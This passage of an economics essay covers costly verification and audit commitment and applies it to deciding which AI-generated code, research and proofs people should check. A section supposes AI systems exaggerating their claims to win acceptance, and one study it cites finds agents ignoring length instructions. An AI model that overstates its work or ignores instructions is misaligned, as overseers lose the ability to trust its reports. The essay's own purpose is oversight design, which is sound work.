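So the translation can be used to calculate the best rule, but it does not show whether the principal would follow that rule. *Mechanisms with Evidence* warns that the result on commitment may not hold when checks are costly, and Erlanson and Kleiner state that it does not.

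Still, the result suggests that a funder doesn't have to promise to investigate anyone if it can get applicants to hand over proof and can read that proof at almost no cost. If reading the proof takes a reviewer a week, the funder again faces a costly check that it would rather skip.

### When agents choose how good their projects are

The evidence result takes the distribution of values as given. In *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, Preusser (2022) shows that commitment becomes valuable again when an agent can influence that distribution. In one of his applications, a regional government invests in a project, choosing how risky the investment is, and then asks a funding agency to approve the project. The government can always prove what the project is worth.

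Suppose the project is worth 0.4 on average, approving it costs the agency 0.5, and the government loses almost nothing by taking risks. If the agency can't commit, it approves any project worth at least 0.5. The government then chooses an investment that has an 80 percent chance of being worth 0.5 and is otherwise worth nothing. This gets the project approved as often as possible, but the agency gains nothing because every project it approves is worth exactly what it costs.

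If regulations require a value of at least 0.8, the government does best with a project that is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0. The agency then approves half the time and gains 0.3 from each approval, for an average gain of 0.15. To get this average, it has to reject projects worth 0.6 or 0.7, even though it would gain by approving them.

A high bar can also discourage the government from investing in anything risky. Preusser finds that the best rule may therefore have two cutoffs. The agency approves every project above the upper one and none between the two. It may also approve some below the lower one, chosen at random, to compensate the government for the cost of investing. Under slightly stronger assumptions, this form is still optimal if the agency has to pay for an audit to learn a project's value.

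Without commitment, the agency typically does no better than if it decided without any information. This holds if risk costs the government anything at all and the agency believes any proof it sees, even proof it didn't expect. If the distribution of values were fixed, the agency could approve everything worth more than 0.5, and no rule would do better.

Preusser contrasts this with a 2021 paper by Ben-Porath and coauthors, in which agents influence what they can prove but not what they are worth. In that setting, commitment can still have no value. He also cites a 2020 result by Silva that commitment has value when the evidence is imperfect.

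### Audits and lies that are both random

Another line of work assumes that the principal will check only when a check is worth its cost. Some agents must then lie, because the principal would have no reason to check if every claim were true.

Suppose a funder has one applicant, who is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and keeping the money is worth 0.5. Checking the applicant's claim costs 0.08. If he is caught lying, he loses the grant and pays a fine equal to what the grant is worth to him. If an applicant worth 0.1 never lied, the funder would never check, and he would then lie, but if he always lied, the funder would always check, and he would then stop lying.

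In equilibrium, a quarter of weak applicants claim to be strong, so one strong claim in five is false. Checking a strong claim saves the funder 0.4 if the claim is false, so the expected saving is 0.08, which equals the cost of the check. The funder checks half of the strong claims, so a liar is equally likely to get a grant or a fine of the same size.

With commitment, the funder would also check half of the strong claims, but nobody would lie. The table shows what the funder earns with and without commitment.

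| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| A check costs 0.16 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| The fine is twice as large | 0.687 | 0.650 |

If the funder can't commit to a checking rule, expensive checks do much more harm, because the funder finds checking worthwhile only when applicants lie more often. A larger fine doesn't help the funder. Each check deters lying more, so the funder checks less often, and the same share of weak applicants lie.

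In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) studies a principal that buys from a producer whose costs may be high or low. The principal can audit a claim of high costs. The idea goes back to his dissertation, *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991), where the principal audits at random and can't ensure that the producer always tells the truth. An audit is more likely than it would be if the principal could commit.

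Khalil's principal can also change the contract to give itself a reason to audit. When costs are high, the best contract sets a higher output than the principal would order if it knew the costs. A larger order presumably raises the amount at stake in a false claim, which makes an audit more worthwhile.

### Substitutes for commitment

The simplest substitute for commitment is to pay for the check in advance. If the funder has already hired a reviewer for the week, a check costs nothing more, so any doubt about a claim is enough reason to check it. In the running example, the principal could pay 0.08 up front, ask both agents for their values, and check the higher claim. It wouldn't have to promise to turn away liars. If it picks the best agent given what it has learned, a liar wins only when his true value is higher than his rival's, and he would then have won by telling the truth.

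This earns 0.587, more than half of the way from 0.549 to 0.608. But it works only if the reviewer's time has no other use, because otherwise the principal will again be tempted to take him off the check.

A principal can also delegate checking decisions to someone who isn't tempted to depart from the checking rule. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that audits taxpayers. It can commit only to aggregate features of its audit policy, because outsiders can't verify the details of how it divides the audit budget. The government usually does worse than it would with full commitment if it makes the detailed decisions itself, but it can do as well if it delegates them to a manager whose pay depends on the same aggregates.

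A reviewer who earns a bonus for each lie he uncovers, like the principal, has no reason to check if every agent is honest. A fee for each completed check gives him a reason to work even then. Delegation also creates the risk that an agent will bribe the reviewer. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study this problem in *Incentives for corruptible auditors in the absence of commitment*.

Another approach is to limit what the principal knows. In Pollrich's *Mediated audits* (2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who then selects a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it remains unsure about the agent, which can give it a reason to audit. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts generally does worse, because the principal learns too much from his choice.

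When a rule requires checking only a share of claims, publishing the random draws helps others see whether the principal followed it. If a funder promises to check half of all strong claims and then skips one, nobody else can tell whether the draw left it out or the funder broke its promise. A public lottery held after the claims are in shows which ones the funder must check. The favored-agent rule doesn't need a lottery, because the claims determine whom to check. In both cases, publication only makes a broken promise visible, and somebody must still penalize the principal for it.

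Reputation can give the principal a reason to keep its promise to check if it makes similar awards often. Suppose that skipping one check saves 0.08 now, but that agents never trust the principal again, so it earns 0.549 per later award instead of 0.608. It will then keep its promise if the next award matters to it at least 58 percent as much as the current one. If it could still earn 0.569 after losing the agents' trust, the threshold rises to about 67 percent. A research funder with annual grants could easily meet either condition, but a government that builds one hospital every few decades probably couldn't.

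Preusser mentions regulations and legal precedent as other sources of commitment. A judge can benefit from a reputation for being tough on overeager prosecutors, because prosecutors then bring stronger evidence. But he thinks a judge could not realistically commit to convicting defendants who are probably innocent, which the best rule may require. He also notes that regulations may not fit a one-off decision.

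For reputation to work, later agents must also find out whether the principal made the checks its rule requires. The winner usually knows whether the principal checked him, but he has no reason to complain if it didn't. The losers would complain, but they can't see whether the check took place. A principal that relies on its reputation should therefore publish a record of its checks, including those that confirmed an honest claim.

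## Choosing which AI proposals to verify

The grant problem also arises when AI systems propose work and people decide which proposals to accept. A system can propose a change to a program, an experiment to run, or a proof of a theorem, and state how good it expects the proposal to be. People must then trust that statement, investigate it, or do something else. The table shows what the model's terms mean in this setting.

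| | Software | Research | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good | A merge into the shared code | An experiment slot or computing time | A place among accepted results |
| The claim | The change works and is useful | The project will succeed | The theorem is true and new |
| The check | Human review | Replication or expert grading | Formal proof or expert refereeing |
| The default | Leave the code alone | The incumbent system's project | Treat the problem as open |

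The model fits software least well, because a team can merge many changes at once. The scarce resource is instead the reviewers' time, and each change competes mainly with leaving the code as it is.

### How scarce checks are

Developers submit changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which a colleague is supposed to review before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

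| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number of changes that received review comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that received none quadrupled.

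It's less clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which put no limits on its developers' use of AI tools.

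Public code shows a similar pattern with more exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI-related code of 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of it. The gap disappears when the study weights its figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30 percent for contributors the study calls "fleet operators".

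Checking AI-written code may also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge.

Mathematics has a much larger backlog. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of computing on average, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a proof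 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Human experts have to check the rest. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Of the three, open-ended research probably takes the most work to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The researchers could study only two papers because grading took experts days.

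### Three systems with different checking costs

Suppose a lab has computing time for one project, and three AI systems each propose one. Each proposal's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each system knows its own proposal's value. A computer can mostly check System A's work, so a check costs 0.02. System B's work needs an ordinary review, which costs 0.08. System C does open-ended research that experts would have to study for days, which costs 0.32.

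For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, t* is the square root of twice the checking cost.

| | Checking cost c | t* | t* − c | Claim needed to win after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| System C | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

System C has the highest t* − c, so it becomes the default. It gets the computing time without a check unless A claims more than 0.50 or B claims more than 0.56. In that case, the lab checks the system whose claim minus checking cost is highest.

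With C as the default, the lab earns 0.675 on average after subtracting the cost of checks. It would earn 0.651 with B as the default, 0.644 with A, and 0.642 if it checked every winner. Many people would choose to trust A because it is the easiest to audit, but that also means the lab saves almost nothing by not checking it.

The lab still makes a check 72 percent of the time, but it nearly always checks A or B. System C wins 30 percent of the time, and the lab checks its work in only about one of every thirteen of those wins. This recommendation is uncomfortable for a lab that worries about systems it can't inspect. It depends on the easily overlooked assumption that the lab gains nothing by leaving the computer idle.

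### Adding a status quo worth 0.5

Now suppose the lab's current use of the computing time is worth 0.5. This is more than C's 0.48, so the status quo becomes the default. The lab adopts a proposal only after checking it, and it checks only claims that exceed 0.5 by more than the checking cost. A therefore has to claim more than 0.52, B more than 0.58, and C more than 0.82.

| | System C as the default | Status quo as the default |
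|---|---|---|
| A wins | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| B wins | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| C wins unchecked | 28.0% | Never |
| C wins after a check | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| The lab keeps the status quo | – | 24.7% |
| Lab's average payoff | 0.675 | 0.679 |

C's proposals are worth 0.5 on average, the same as the status quo. The lab still prefers the status quo as its default, because it can then switch to C's project on the rare occasions when C has an excellent one and can prove it.

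The lab's payoff hardly changes, but C now has an incentive to become easier to check. With the status quo as the default, C's chance of winning would rise from 7 to 25 percent if it were as easy to check as B. An agent can sometimes gain by making itself hard to check, as earlier sections showed, but not when the principal has a good enough alternative.

The alternative has to be worth more than C's t* − c to rule out adopting C's work unchecked. This threshold rises with the cost of checking C, but never above the average value of C's proposals, which is 0.5 here. A lab whose status quo is worth more than a system's average proposal should therefore never adopt that system's work unchecked, however high the cost of checking.

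This matters most when a bad proposal can do serious damage. Suppose 5 percent of C's proposals would cause a loss of 10 and the rest are as before. C's average value falls from 0.5 to −0.025, so doing nothing is now a better default than C, even if doing nothing is worth 0. Rare successes would change this only if they raised C's average above the value of the status quo.

Higher stakes also lower checking costs relative to the value of the proposals. Making every proposal worth ten times as much, with the same effort per review, is equivalent to dividing the checking costs by ten. C's t* − c then falls to 0.22 on the original scale, so even a fairly poor status quo can replace C.

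The checks do have to be good. Suppose the lab is choosing only between C, 5 percent of whose proposals are disasters, and the status quo, worth 0.5. With perfect checks and honest claims, the lab gains about 15 per 1,000 proposals by checking C's claims above 0.82. If C instead claims that all its disastrous proposals are excellent, and checks miss one in ten of them, the lab loses about 53 per 1,000 and would do better to ignore C.

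### Checking only claims that beat the default

The first practical lesson from the favored-agent rule is to read the claims before deciding what to check. Suppose a lab fills one slot from many proposals, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and can check only some of its awards. It could choose those awards at random, or it could name a default and set a threshold that rival claims exceed only as often as the lab can run a check.

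The table uses 39 and 21 percent, the shares of pull requests that received a commented review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The table leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Share of awards checked | Random checks, best possible result | Threshold, 2 proposals | Threshold, 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.694 |
| 21% | 0.529 | 0.584 | 0.605 |

Picking a proposal blindly earns 0.5. Random checks improve on this only slightly, because a weak system that exaggerates is usually not caught. The threshold directs the same number of checks to cases where the result can change which proposal is chosen.

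So when proposals multiply and reviewers don't, a lab should raise the bar for getting a review instead of making every review thinner.

Reviewers don't seem to follow such a rule in practice. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. This might be sensible if these developers mostly submit small, safe changes, but they are also the people a project knows least about.

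Some proposed changes should be accepted without review. Suppose a change is equally likely to be worth anything from −0.2 to 1, a review costs 0.08, and leaving the code alone is worth 0. Accepting every change unread yields 0.40 on average, while reviewing the promising ones yields 0.35. If the worst change is instead worth −1, accepting everything yields an average of 0 and reviewing yields 0.21. The two policies do equally well when the worst change is worth about −0.39.

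A team can therefore exempt whole classes of changes from review if the damage they could do is limited. But it has to define those classes by something the system can't misstate, such as which files a change touches. Otherwise the system could avoid review by labeling a change low-risk.

### Correcting claims for selection

A published list of an AI system's successes is a selection, even when every entry is honest. OpenAI's manuscripts form 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the successes, because wrong proofs that pass checking make up a larger share of a list when most attempts fail. For example, if the model had solved only 400 of the 4,000 problems, and the published list included all the correct proofs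 and 5 percent of the wrong ones, 31 percent of the published results would be wrong.

Selection can also bias the checks. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could consult several AI reviewing tools. One was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The most favorable of several noisy reviews is usually too favorable, just as the highest of several estimates is usually too high. A lab should ask to see every review or choose the reviewer itself.

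Acceptance by human reviewers is also imperfect evidence of a paper's quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

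To work out how much to discount a system's claims, a lab needs records of what the system claimed and what checks later showed. The evidence so far is limited. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test with research-level mathematics. At least five attempts are probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts found an error in one that had inspired confidence. Ten problems are far too few to calculate a discount. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review, so building a record would take up the time of the same scarce experts.

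### Why more proposals don't make up for weak checks

Generating more proposals helps the lab little, as the table of random and targeted checks shows, even though generating a proposal usually costs much less than checking one. With random checks on 21 percent of awards, the lab can't earn more than 0.529, however many proposals it generates. This is the payoff ceiling from limited penalties, since an exaggerating system goes unchecked 79 percent of the time. With a threshold, the limit is 0.605, and the lab gets within 0.021 of it with only two proposals.

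Increasing checks from 21 to 39 percent raises the payoff more than any increase in the number of proposals. With a hundred proposals and a threshold, the payoff rises from 0.605 to 0.694.

A lab might hope to get around this with automated reviewers, which cost little, but they help only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones. In the experiment with the two research questions, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the tool recognizes quality or just rejects everything. A lab could find out by running the tool on a mixture of work already known to be good or bad.

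A formal proof is a much stronger check, but it shows only that a statement follows from its assumptions, not that the statement is new or interesting. Scientific American reports that mathematicians found one result by OpenAI's model Astra less novel than it had first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The computer may also have checked something other than what the paper says. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

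In the model's terms, formal proof reveals only part of a proposal's value, but it does so with little effort. A lab should therefore use it to screen out false results and reserve its experts for judging which true results matter.

### Fixing the rule beforehand

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. A reviewer, like the principal in the previous section, is tempted to skip a check that he expects to confirm the claim, and more so as work piles up. At their company, the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which.

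A rule written in advance could state what the default is, how strong a claim must be to get a review, which changes are exempt, and what happens when reviewers run out of time. The last is probably the most important, because people are most likely to improvise when time runs out.

OpenAI's mathematical releases show why it matters whether proofs are checked before or after publication. For a smaller set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its staff helped to formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. The company published the 722 manuscripts before much of the checking was done. It withdrew three of them within a day and revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told reporters that the company should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

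The company went to the other extreme with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics. A committee of five physicists is keeping the proof private until they are convinced it is correct. This is a commitment to check the proof before accepting it, but it also prevents everyone else from checking it, so outsiders have to trust the committee.

### Do AI systems want to be chosen?

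All of these rules were designed for agents who want the resource and will exaggerate to get it. An AI system can behave this way without human-like desires. If its developers keep the versions whose proposals people accept, later versions may exaggerate because exaggeration helped earlier versions get their proposals accepted.

The best evidence here, though limited, points the other way. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be judged by conference standards, and found no signs of hidden or misrepresented results in the logs. The agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the experiments failed, and reported that their own papers fell short of acceptance. Agents that sought acceptance above all else would not have done that. However, the study covers only a few runs, and it did not penalize the agents for honesty.

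If systems always report honestly, the lab doesn't need checks to deter lies. In the example with three systems and no status quo, it could accept the highest claim and earn 0.75. If all three systems exaggerate, the same policy earns 0.5. The favored-agent rule earns 0.675 in both cases. A lab that thinks either all three exaggerate or none does should use the rule if it puts the chance of exaggeration above 30 percent.

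An honest system can still judge its own work poorly. The agents in the experiment treated small, weak tests as proof that a whole approach had failed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". As with the honest but uncertain agents discussed earlier, checks should go where they are most informative, which is not necessarily to the highest claim.

### Are their errors independent?

Copies of one AI model violate the assumption that the agents' values are independent. They have the same training and blind spots, so agreement among ten copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

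Different models may fail in the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The second system reproduced nearly all the same failures. One repeated experiment can't show how general this is, but a lab shouldn't assume that using models from two companies gives it two independent assessments.

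Shared errors do the most damage when the lab compares proposals with a status quo that doesn't share them. Suppose three proposals are worth 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and a shared flaw makes each look better by 0.15. The lab still ranks them correctly, but the best one appears to be worth 0.60, so the lab prefers it to a status quo worth 0.50. Comparing the proposals with each other will never reveal this mistake.

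Dependence also makes some checks more valuable, because one check can settle several claims. For example, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee with time for only one of the three should have started with the first. Similarly, a lab with fifty proposals from copies of one model may learn more by checking one thoroughly, along with one from an unrelated source, than by looking briefly at all fifty.

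### Do penalties matter to them?

If being chosen shapes an AI system's behavior, losing the good is a sufficient penalty for a false claim. A penalty imposed after the award works only if the system still has something to lose. A company can bar a contractor from future work, but a model that its developer will replace in three months has no future work to lose.

The research agents responded poorly even to plain rules. Despite strict instructions about length, both wrote papers that exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. When their own reviewing tool rated their drafts as not good enough, they mostly added caveats. This suggests that a lab can't just announce a penalty and assume that the system's claims will become more careful. However, the agents' behavior looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a calculated risk, so it doesn't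 show how a system would respond to a penalty for lying.

Penalties may work better on the system's developer. OpenAI decided which manuscripts to publish, and its reputation suffers when one of them is wrong. The model may therefore work better with the developer as the agent, since the developer outlasts any one version and can change how the next one reports its confidence. A lab that receives proposals from several developers could keep a record for each and demand stronger claims from those whose earlier claims failed a check, whichever version made them.
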